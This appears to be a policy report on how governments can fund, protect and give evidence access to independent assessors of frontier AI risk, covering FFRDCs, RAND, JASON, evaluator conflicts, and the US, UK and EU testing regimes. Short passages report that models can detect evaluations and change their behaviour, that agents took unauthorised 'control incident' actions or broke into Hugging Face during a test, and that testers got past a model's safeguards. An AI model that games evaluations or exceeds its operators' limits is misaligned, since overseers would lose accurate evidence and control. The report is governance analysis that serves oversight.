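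A centre that has used this access to read a company's trade secrets would have an unfair advantage when competing with it, so *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* forbids the centre to compete for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. The sponsoring agreement must also state whether the centre may work for anyone besides its sponsor, and for whom. It lasts at most five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five years at a time.

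Before renewing, the sponsor reviews whether it still needs the centre, whether somebody else could do the work, and whether the centre is cost-effective. Under *35.017-4 Reviewing FFRDC's*, the head of the sponsoring agency makes the final decision, and the agency also judges how well the centre has kept its objectivity and independence, even though a critical report from the centre might embarrass the agency.

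| How a sponsor can shape the work | What the FFRDC rules change | What they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The work must fit the centre's stated mission | The sponsor still commissions each study |
| Choosing the authors | The sponsor picks an institution for years, and the institution staffs each study | The sponsor can send an awkward question to a different centre |
| Editing or withholding the text | The centre has a duty to be objective | The centre has no general right to publish |
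| Renewing the money | The relationship can last five years before a formal review | The sponsor decides on renewal and can order fewer studies in the meantime |

The rules therefore remove most of the sponsor's control over who writes a particular study and weaken the pressure to please the sponsor so that it renews funding. They do little to limit the sponsor's influence over the study's question or text.

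The government is rewriting this regulation. *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025) shows the old and new wording side by side, and the new version mostly renumbers and simplifies the rules on FFRDCs. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, by Sacilotto, Howard and Sizemore, reports that four of the twelve rules planned to revise the whole regulation have been proposed.

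Neither version lets an agency set up a new centre for AI quickly. The agency must show that existing sources can't meet the need, publish its intention in advance, and notify the White House science office. If Defense Department money would fund the centre, the agency must also report to Congress and wait 60 days. The government must also have enough expertise of its own to judge the centre's work. That condition could be harder to meet, especially for an agency that wants an FFRDC because it can't hire AI specialists.

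### RAND and the money for AI research

Each FFRDC's sponsoring agreement sets the limits on its outside work, and those limits need not cover the organisation that runs it. RAND, for example, operates four FFRDCs and also accepts money from foundations and private companies. The Federation of American Scientists is therefore a little too confident when it argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that FFRDCs could check AI tests because limits on outside work keep them from taking developers' money.

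More than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors fund RAND, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*, and it does most of its research for governments, universities and other non-profits. Its list of large US government sponsors for fiscal year 2025 includes the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Pentagon's AI office and the State Department bureau that hired Gladstone. RAND says its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, regardless of who funds it.

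Bryan Gabbard, who first joined RAND in 1971, sees limits to this arrangement. He told RAND that the armed forces, civil agencies and foundations all arrive with a problem they want solved, but "the most important questions have no customers." He and his wife gave $60,000 towards such questions, and colleagues roughly doubled it. Questions about advanced AI once had no customers either, as Gladstone's founders found at their early briefings.

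RAND's work on AI had a much richer donor in Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October. Later gifts included $2.5 million in 2024, $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center and, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, $2.5 million in May 2025. These five gifts total $27 million.

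All five gifts were for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. On paper, these terms protect RAND's independence well, since the donor sets no research question and approves no text. But the donor explained the first gift partly by its admiration for Matheny's earlier work, and it has since made several separate decisions to give again. A donor has little need to choose the questions when it funds someone whose priorities it shares. The money let RAND study a subject that agencies had neglected, and it also put a large research budget behind one donor's concerns.

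This became a public controversy in December 2023, when Politico reported on RAND's part in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI. Much of the public record comes from a hostile source, a 2024 letter to Matheny from Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which covered safety testing and reports by developers. He added that the order contained all six policy recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress the month before.

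RAND's spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND has also said that Matheny had no role in writing the order. The two accounts differ over how much finished text RAND supplied, but in both, RAND supplied ideas that the White House used. The match with the testimony is weak evidence that RAND did more than that, because the White House might already have agreed with RAND or found the same ideas elsewhere.

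Cruz's case about motive is weaker. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, although Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. He also described Matheny as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, but Matheny had left the trust in December 2023, nine months before the letter, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) is critical of these networks, but it says that donors often support people who already agree with them. It also reports that Moskovitz moved his roughly $500 million stake in Anthropic to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

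No public evidence shows that a donor dictated a RAND finding or a line of the order. But RAND still risked its credibility by helping to draft the order, because an organisation that has written part of a regulation has a reason to keep finding the threat serious. Cruz also cast doubt on RAND's AI work by citing its contracts with the Department of Homeland Security on a separate subject, misinformation.

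### How the Pentagon dropped JASON

JASON is a group of a few dozen scientists, mostly from universities, who have advised the US government on technical questions since 1960. Its members hold security clearances, work on studies together for part of the summer, and choose new members themselves. MITRE, a non-profit that also runs FFRDCs, manages the contract. In a 2017 study for the Pentagon, the group reported rapid progress in AI but no sign of similar progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broadly human abilities. Later progress in AI makes that conclusion look too relaxed, but the group reached it independently of its sponsor's excitement about AI.

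In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which then held JASON's contract, wanted the group to admit people the agency had chosen. JASON's members refused, and the agency ended its support. Another Pentagon office took over the contract later that year.

In March 2019 the Pentagon's research and engineering office told MITRE to wind up JASON's work by the end of April. Most people learned of this from a congressional hearing on 9 April. The department said it now needed only one study and that the change made economic sense. Some scientists suspected that officials disliked the group's independence, but nobody has produced proof. This form of pressure is hard to police because a sponsor can decline to renew a contract without saying whether it objected to the price or the advice.

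The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear warheads, saved the summer's studies with a short-term contract. Congress then used the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 to push the Pentagon into a new arrangement with JASON through a different office. JASON also found work with the National Science Foundation, which published the group's study of foreign influence on university research in December 2019.

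The nuclear agency had a reason to let JASON go. In 2006 the group had found that the plutonium cores of most warhead types would last at least a century, which weakened the argument for making new ones soon. Some sponsors value a critic, but relying on that would be unwise. JASON survived because other agencies could pay for it and because members of Congress noticed it was at risk. A small contractor in the same position would probably have lost its staff within a few months.

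### Measured bias in drug and device studies

Stories about individual sponsors can't show how much funding usually affects results. Medicine has better data because researchers have run thousands of comparable studies and reported who paid for them. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an international network that pools medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors.

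Most of the results are risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 means that favourable results were 27% more common in industry-sponsored studies than in the others, and a ratio of 1 would mean they were equally common in both.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry compared with other sponsors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The results on effectiveness favoured the product | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
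| The overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| The results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| The conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would. The interval for harms is so wide that it rules out very little. The last row is perhaps the most useful for anyone who commissions reports. Industry-sponsored studies were less likely to reach conclusions that agreed with their own data, so some of the bias entered during the writing.

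The industry-sponsored studies scored about the same as the others on most checks for bias and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But a sponsor can run a rigorous trial and still tilt the outcome, for example by testing its drug against a weak alternative or by leaving disappointing trials unpublished. The sponsor of an AI assessment can similarly choose a convenient question or withhold the report, and a reviewer who checks only the methods will miss both.

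These figures don't transfer directly to AI. The comparisons are observational, and companies may simply be better at picking drugs that work. A drug company also profits when its product looks good, while a government agency might want an alarming assessment to support its budget or a reassuring one to support its policy. Bias could push government assessments in either direction, and an average across many sponsors might hide it. The medical evidence applies much more closely to AI developers who pay for tests of their own models. Those tests probably leave more room for bias than drug trials do, because the methods are less settled and the results are more open to interpretation. This is a guess based on how the work is done, and nobody has a large enough set of comparable AI assessments to test it.

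### Evaluators who depend on the developer

Pressure on outside testers can affect the results a government relies on. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers of frontier models mostly decide whether an outside evaluation happens, and often choose and pay the evaluator. An evaluator that wants repeat business then has a reason to be lenient. They compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could try another, and investors relied on the ratings until the housing market collapsed.

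An evaluator that refuses developers' money can still depend on them for access. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it uses free access and computing credits from them. A developer that dislikes a report can stop inviting the evaluator back, or allow it only a few days when it needs weeks. Government testing institutes have their own budgets but face the same problem when access is voluntary.

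In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies, with access similar to employees'. Kalkar and colleagues report that there are already disputes over what such evaluators may publish, and worry that evaluators working inside a company will come to see its view of the risks as normal. Anthropic also created an evaluation business with the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies had formed a group in December 2025 to help clients adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A damaging evaluation of Claude could therefore reduce sales in another part of Accenture.

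Kalkar and colleagues would rule out that kind of arrangement. They argue that an evaluator should not sell advice or repairs to a company it evaluates, by analogy with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars financial auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit. Advice can earn more than the audit, and an auditor that has told a company how to fix a problem will later be judging its own advice. The rule has a drawback while the field is small, because few people understand these systems and whoever finds a flaw may know best how to fix it. But an evaluator can still describe a flaw in enough detail for the developer's engineers to reproduce it, and include that work in the fee for the test.

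Kalkar and colleagues propose charging developers compulsory fees that would go into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Companies and evaluators would have no role in governing the fund. It would keep a reserve for retests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Kalkar and colleagues all belong to a foundation for independent evaluation, so they have a stake in a plan that would bring evaluators steady work. Their reasoning still holds up, because companies couldn't reward lenient evaluators by choosing them again.

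Compulsory fees don't always remove the pressure of renewal, though they can make it milder. US drug companies have paid for part of the regulator's review work since 1992, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the regulator negotiates the terms with the industry first.

### Terms that protect independence

A sponsor that wants a believable answer can use the contract to limit its own power to interfere. The simplest step is to commit the money for the whole study at the start, so that an unwelcome interim finding doesn't endanger the rest of the work. For a standing body, several years of funding is better, but US agencies can seldom promise it because Congress provides much of their money a year at a time and federal contracts normally let the government cancel for its own convenience. The contract can still require a notice period long enough to finish the current study.

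Having several funders helps only if the body could survive losing any one of them. RAND has more than 380 funders in total, but the relevant number is how many pay for its AI work. It also helps if the funders want different things. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and it uses separate committees to oversee its research and review the results. An AI equivalent might combine a government grant with compulsory fees from developers.

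The contract should give the authors a right to publish. It should let the sponsor check the draft for secrets and factual errors by a fixed date, and require the sponsor to give written reasons for each cut. If the sponsor doesn't reply by then, the authors can publish everything that isn't classified. No contract can override the law on classified information, but this term stops an agency from blocking a report by never finishing its review.

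Besides listing its donors, an assessor should disclose who paid for each study, how much they paid, and who proposed the question. Cruz asked RAND to identify staff who had advised the government on the order and staff whom another organisation had paid. An assessor should publish such facts before anyone demands them. If its staff draft policy for officials, it should say so and, where it can, release the drafts. Evaluators who own shares in a developer, or whose close relatives do, should not work on assessments of that company. Disclosure won't remove the bias, though. Lundh and colleagues could compare the two groups of studies only because the sponsors were known, and the industry-sponsored ones were still more favourable.

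Finally, the official who receives the findings shouldn't be able to dismiss the assessors without someone else's agreement. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, offers a partial model. Meta pays for the board through a trust, and trustees with fixed terms must agree before anyone ends a member's contract. But the trust still needs top-ups from Meta, so this arrangement protects individual members better than it protects the board. A government could require officials to give written reasons and notify a legislative committee before ending an assessor's contract. In 2019, that rule would at least have alerted Congress before the Pentagon sent its letter ending JASON's contract.

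Most of this would be excessive for a single study on a budget like Gladstone's. Full funding at the start and a right to publish would be enough, and neither would add much to the price.

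## Getting access to models, data and intelligence

An assessor with secure funding and a right to publish still needs evidence. Developers hold most of the evidence about a frontier model, because they run it long before customers do and keep records of its behavior. Most of what governments know about the people who might misuse it is held by their intelligence agencies. Governments can get developers' evidence through voluntary agreements, a formal procedure set up by executive order, or a law that compels companies to provide it.

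### What an assessor needs to see

Testers who can start only on release day discover a dangerous ability at the same time as the people who might misuse it. They would also miss models that a company uses internally and never sells. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in the summer of 2026, so a government that examined only products on sale would have had no reason to look at those agents.

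Assessors need a version of the model with reduced safeguards, as well as the version customers will get. When a public model refuses to help with a weapon, a tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or was trained to refuse. The difference matters because safeguards can fail. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got past its safeguards with publicly available methods, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). Assessors can use the version with reduced safeguards to find out what the model could do for someone who defeats the safeguards or steals the weights, and the customer version to test how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

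A developer's own test results usually cover more than an outsider can test in a few weeks. The company can compare versions of a model during training and repeat a test often enough to catch rare behaviour. An assessor without those results may see a poor score and never learn that the model did much better with more time or better tools. Testers also need a record of every step an agent took, because a final score can hide mistakes. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight, which can miss a huge mistake the agent made on the way.

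Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and argues that even full access to weights and training logs doesn't solve this problem. A reassuring result may therefore mean either that the model is harmless or that it detected the test and changed its behaviour.

Incident records show how AI systems behave in situations nobody designed a test for. In October 2026 CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary practices for developers, built around what they call control incidents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* defines a control incident as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. The agencies also ask developers to share near-misses. Without such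 reports, an assessor would hear mainly about failures that hurt somebody outside the company.

The definition excludes some cases that an assessor has to learn about from other sources. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that when an agent follows instructions planted by an attacker, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. Those cases belong in ordinary cybersecurity reports, so an assessor who saw only the control incidents would learn much less about agents that attackers had hijacked than about agents that strayed on their own.

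Classified intelligence covers the people and states behind a threat. It may reveal that a foreign agency is trying to steal model weights, or that a terrorist group has recruited someone with laboratory training. Without it, an assessor may overrate a capability that no known group wants, or dismiss one that a group is already using. Testers also need classified knowledge to check some of a model's answers. For example, only someone cleared to know how a nuclear weapon works can reliably tell whether a model's description of one is correct.

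### Testing by agreement in the United States

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops standards and measurement methods. NIST already had experience with voluntary testing, because it has ranked face recognition software submitted by developers since 2017. In August 2024 the new institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release.

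It published two evaluations that year. The first compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three other models on biology, cyber attacks and software development, and tested its safeguards. The second covered OpenAI's o1 and came out on 18 December, thirteen days after the full model's release. The government had examined o1 before its release, but customers could start using it before they could read the findings.

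In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the centre kept testing models, although people who followed it had expected a shift from safety to speeding up AI. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Together with the renegotiated OpenAI and Anthropic agreements, these brought the total to five developers.

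By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave the centre versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, so staff from other agencies can apply secret knowledge to the results.

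Those agencies take part through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which the institute set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the original members, including the Defense Department (with the NSA), the Energy Department (with ten national laboratories), Homeland Security (with CISA) and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. They develop tests together, carry out joint risk assessments and look for weaknesses in models by trying to make them misbehave.

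TRAINS combines CAISI's relationships with AI developers and the nuclear laboratories' expertise in weapons, because no laboratory or intelligence agency has both. CAISI itself has little expertise in weapons. The taskforce can't get a model from a company that refuses to provide one, so its work depends on the same voluntary agreements.

CAISI is also fragile. Axios reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was out as director after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The centre receives $10 million a year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Brookings had urged Congress to give the institute a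 permanent basis in law. Lutnick renamed the centre as commerce secretary, and without that legal basis a secretary can redirect it almost as easily.

### Britain's institute and one of its tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also depends on developers' consent. No statute entitles it to see a model, and it has no power to stop a release. The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff.

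In April 2026 UK AISI published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. One part used puzzles in which the model had to find and exploit a software weakness to retrieve hidden text. It solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. In another part it tried to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that UK AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

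The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore said it couldn't be sure that the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

Ten attempts are also too few to pin down a success rate. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Suppose the true chance is 30% and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tried ten times would then get in at least once with this probability:

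1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then shut the attacker out. The attempts would no longer be independent, so the 97% could be far too high. The assessor can't estimate the error from a test without defenders.

To turn the result into a judgement about real-world threat, an assessor would still have to take these steps:

1. Repeat the test against networks with working defences and people watching them.
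2. Find out who can use the model, which safeguards apply to them and how well the developer protects the weights from theft.
3. Estimate uplift by comparing the model with what the same attackers could do using older models, ordinary hacking tools or hired experts.
4. Use intelligence and police records to judge which groups would want to mount such an attack.
5. Estimate how many hospitals, banks and other organisations have networks as weak as the simulated one, and how much harm a takeover would cause.
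6. Forecast how soon cheaper or openly available models will match this one, and whether defenders can use similar models to repair their systems first.

Model testers can do the first step and part of the third. The other steps require evidence from developers, intelligence agencies, the police and the organisations at risk.

### What EO 14409 adds

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives voluntary testing in the United States a more formal procedure, though only for cyber capabilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to build a classified process for measuring what models can do. These departments also had to set the threshold of capability at which a model counts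 as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether each model meets that threshold after consulting other officials.

Developers can choose to ask whether a model meets the threshold. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that receive it early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose those partners. This limited release may come well before the public one. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

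A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is probably enough for automated tests on a simulated network, but it would be tight for a study that recruits novices, trains them and measures whether a model helps them do something difficult.

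The order's narrow scope could matter more than its timetable. A model that was excellent at helping with pathogens but poor at hacking wouldn't meet the threshold, so the 30-day procedure wouldn't apply to it. CAISI could still examine it under its own agreements, but the order makes NIST a consultant and puts the NSA in charge. National Law Review notes that this departs from NIST's traditional role in AI standards and benchmarks.

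The NSA has secret knowledge of foreign hackers that NIST doesn't have, but outsiders can't check its work. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch errors.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline in early August. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At least one important model has gone through a review. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company had submitted Astra, its first model rated "critical" for cyber capability, in remarks that NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* relayed from Axios.

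### Could officials use vetting against a company?

Officials who control early access could use it to hurt a company they dislike, even without a licensing law. In June 2026, before the framework was ready, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). OpenAI announced on 26 June that it was restricting the release. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

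A few weeks' delay can be expensive for a company whose rival is about to release a similar model. The company would struggle to prove unfair treatment, because the NSA's threshold is secret and the criteria for trusted partners are not public. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that needs discretion and secrecy.

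Anthropic has particular reason to worry about favouritism. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift limits on military uses of its models, and in June the Commerce Department barred foreign users from two of its models. But OpenAI also had to restrict a release that month, as one would expect from an honest review of models with strong cyber capabilities. The public evidence shows that officials have the means to favour some developers, but it does not show that they have used model testing to do so.

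Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear the opposite abuse, that officials will soften findings to please the industry. The government could help prevent both abuses by publishing its deadlines and its criteria for trusted partners, applying them to every developer, and giving written reasons for any delay. It could do all this without revealing the contents of a test.

### What the European Commission can demand

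The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to evidence that American and British testers can only ask developers to share voluntarily. These powers cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because those models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The Commission's AI Office normally starts by asking a developer for information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company can be fined if it fails to respond or gives an incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

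If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model to see whether the developer is complying with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the office to consult a board of member state representatives before it evaluates a model. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for refusal. Before requesting access, the office may hold a structured discussion with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

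The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows that access to cover the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and to match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while they use it. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' work. This protects the test, because a developer that saw the questions could train its next model to answer them.

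The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider their ties to developers, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. Developers may object to an expert who lacks independence. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the European market while it investigates, if there is preliminary evidence that the developer broke the Act.

These powers have gaps. The Act does not require the Commission to test every frontier model before release. It mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, so it gives the Commission less power over a model that an American developer uses only internally. The Commission also has no intelligence service like the NSA, and member states keep most of their intelligence to themselves, so it could learn a great deal about a model but little about who plans to misuse it.

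| Evidence | Voluntary agreements (CAISI and UK AISI) | EO 14409 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before release | Yes, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, if the developer agrees | The Commission can demand access in some cases, but has no routine test |
| Reduced safeguards | Developers often supply such versions to CAISI | The order does not mention them | Access to weights and system state would allow similar tests |
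| Developer's own results | Whatever the developer shares | The order does not mention them | The Commission can demand them |
| Incident records | Developers can report to CAISI and the NSA | The order sets no reporting duty | Developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents |
| Classified intelligence | CAISI gets help from other agencies through TRAINS | The NSA has its own | Member states hold most of it |
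| If a company refuses | No legal penalty | No legal penalty | Fines |

### What voluntary access gains and loses

Voluntary access is quick to arrange. The US institute, now called CAISI, needed no new law and signed its first two agreements nine months after its creation. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, but the Commission's detailed rules for evaluations took another two years, and by then CAISI had completed its first 40 evaluations.

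Companies also have reasons to cooperate. A government tester may find a flaw before it embarrasses the company, and has access to weapons experts the company can't hire. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A developer that wants the test to succeed will explain how its model works and fix broken tools quickly, while one that is preparing for a fine may send every question through its lawyers.

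The drawback, which private evaluators also face, is that a company can give generous access while the results are reassuring, then withhold a version of the model or let the agreement lapse when they are not. Government testers may not know that a model has been withheld, because the company has no duty to tell them about models it doesn't submit.

Voluntary testing also leaves out developers that don't sign an agreement. Meta, for example, was not among CAISI's five partners in May 2026. CAISI could evaluate a model from China's DeepSeek without an agreement because DeepSeek publishes its weights, but a foreign developer that keeps its weights private can ignore CAISI.

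Private auditors may give companies another reason to limit government access. Leading AI companies promised to work with external auditors under a voluntary pact with the White House in September 2026. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that they have since agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing would have left. One role could be to draw on classified intelligence, which auditors hired by a developer won't usually have.

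A legal power to demand access would help even if officials seldom used it, because companies would know that refusing a request could lead to an order. Until a government has that power, its assessors should at least publish what they asked each developer for and what they didn't receive. They can do this without revealing trade secrets, and readers could then tell whether a reassuring assessment is based on a thorough examination of the model or on three days of testing the public version.

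## Turning evidence into judgements and recording disagreement

The people who combine test results, incident reports and intelligence into a judgement often disagree, because the evidence is thin and they come from different professions. They need to use a method that outsiders can follow and to record their disagreements where officials will see them.

No single method is generally accepted for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in fields such as AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling. They left most of the hard questions open but broadly agreed on a starting point from nuclear engineering. In 1975 US regulators estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure by breaking it into smaller events, giving each a probability and combining the results. Assessors can treat an AI threat in a similar way,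 although nobody can list everything an AI system might do the way engineers can list a reactor's parts.

### From a threat to an estimate

An assessor who follows this approach takes six steps:

1. Split the threat into scenarios. "AI-enabled cyber attack" is too vague to have a probability. A usable scenario names an attacker, a target, a harm and a period.
2. List the events that must all happen for the scenario to end in that harm.
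3. Attach evidence to each event, and mark where an assumption fills a gap.
4. Estimate how likely each event is if the earlier ones have happened, and how bad the harm would be.
5. State separately how much confidence the evidence deserves.
6. Give the draft to people who didn't write it and ask them to attack it.

Every list of scenarios leaves some out, so the probabilities usually understate the total threat. An official deciding which defences to fund can use them anyway, because the ranking may still be right. They aren't enough to declare a model safe, because the danger may lie in a scenario nobody wrote down.

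The number of events in a scenario also affects its estimated probability. Five events with an 80% chance each give a combined chance of 33%, and ten give 11%. An author who adds unnecessary events, or ignores the ways an attacker could get round them, can make almost any threat look unlikely. Workshop participants doubted that finer detail was worthwhile with such sparse data, since it can make guesses look precise.

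Evidence for each event comes from experiments, past incidents and expert opinion. Test scores don't show how often criminals would succeed, and incident records rarely contain enough detail to separate what the AI contributed from what the people did. Assessors therefore usually ask experts to judge what the test results imply for the real world. In a well-run exercise, the experts give their estimates privately, read each other's reasons and then revise, which makes it harder for the most senior person to determine the group's answer.

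Few people know both AI and a field such as hospital security well enough to be useful. Good general forecasters may help, but nobody has established whether they can judge how much an AI model helps with one technical stage of an attack. Some researchers have used language models as cheap simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the system making the estimate is the same kind as the one being assessed.

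Assumptions need their own record. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, issued by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), analysts should separate judgements based on available information from those based only on assumptions. An AI assessor could keep a list of assumptions, with the evidence for each and the event whose estimate depends on it. When a developer releases a much stronger model or the police document a new kind of attack, the list would show which estimates to redo. Most participants in the workshop preferred updating in response to such events to updating only at fixed dates.

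### An invented example

The scenario and all the numbers in this example are invented. An assessor wants to know the chance that, during the next year, criminals will use an AI agent to cripple a large hospital group for more than a week. Three events have to happen:

| Event | Invented estimate | Evidence an assessor might use |
|---|---|---|
| A. A criminal group gets a capable model without working safeguards | 60% | Tests of safeguards, releases of open models, police reports |
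| B. If A happens, the group takes control of the hospitals' network | 30% | Tests on simulated networks, surveys of hospital security |
| C. If A and B happen, the hospitals can't restore their systems within a week | 25% | Records of earlier ransomware attacks |

Because each estimate assumes that the earlier events have happened, the assessor can multiply them:

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.045, or 4.5%

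Suppose a testing institute finds that the latest models can beat networks with active defenders, and the assessor raises B from 30% to 50%. The result becomes 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 7.5%. The other two estimates don't have to change, and a reader who rejects the new figure for B can restore the old one.

The same arithmetic helps an assessor decide where to look for more evidence. If reasonable experts would put B between 10% and 60%, the result ranges from 1.5% to 9%. A range of 40% to 80% for A changes the result only from 3% to 6%. Another month studying hospital defences would therefore be more useful than a month studying which models criminals can get.

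A serious mistake is easy to make at this point. Suppose the assessor had asked three separate groups of experts about the three events, and each group had answered for an average year without assuming that the other events had happened. All three answers depend on how good next year's models turn out to be. Say there is an even chance that the models are strong or modest:

| Next year's models | A | B | C | All three |
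|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (50% chance) | 90% | 50% | 40% | 18% |
| Modest (50% chance) | 30% | 10% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Average of the two | 60% | 30% | 25% | about 9% |

The averages for A, B and C are again 60%, 30% and 25%, and multiplying them gives 4.5%. But the true chance is about 9%. If A and B have happened, the models are probably strong, which makes C more likely too. If the experts had been asked for the chance of each step given the earlier ones, they would have put B at 40% given A, and C at about 38% given both A and B.

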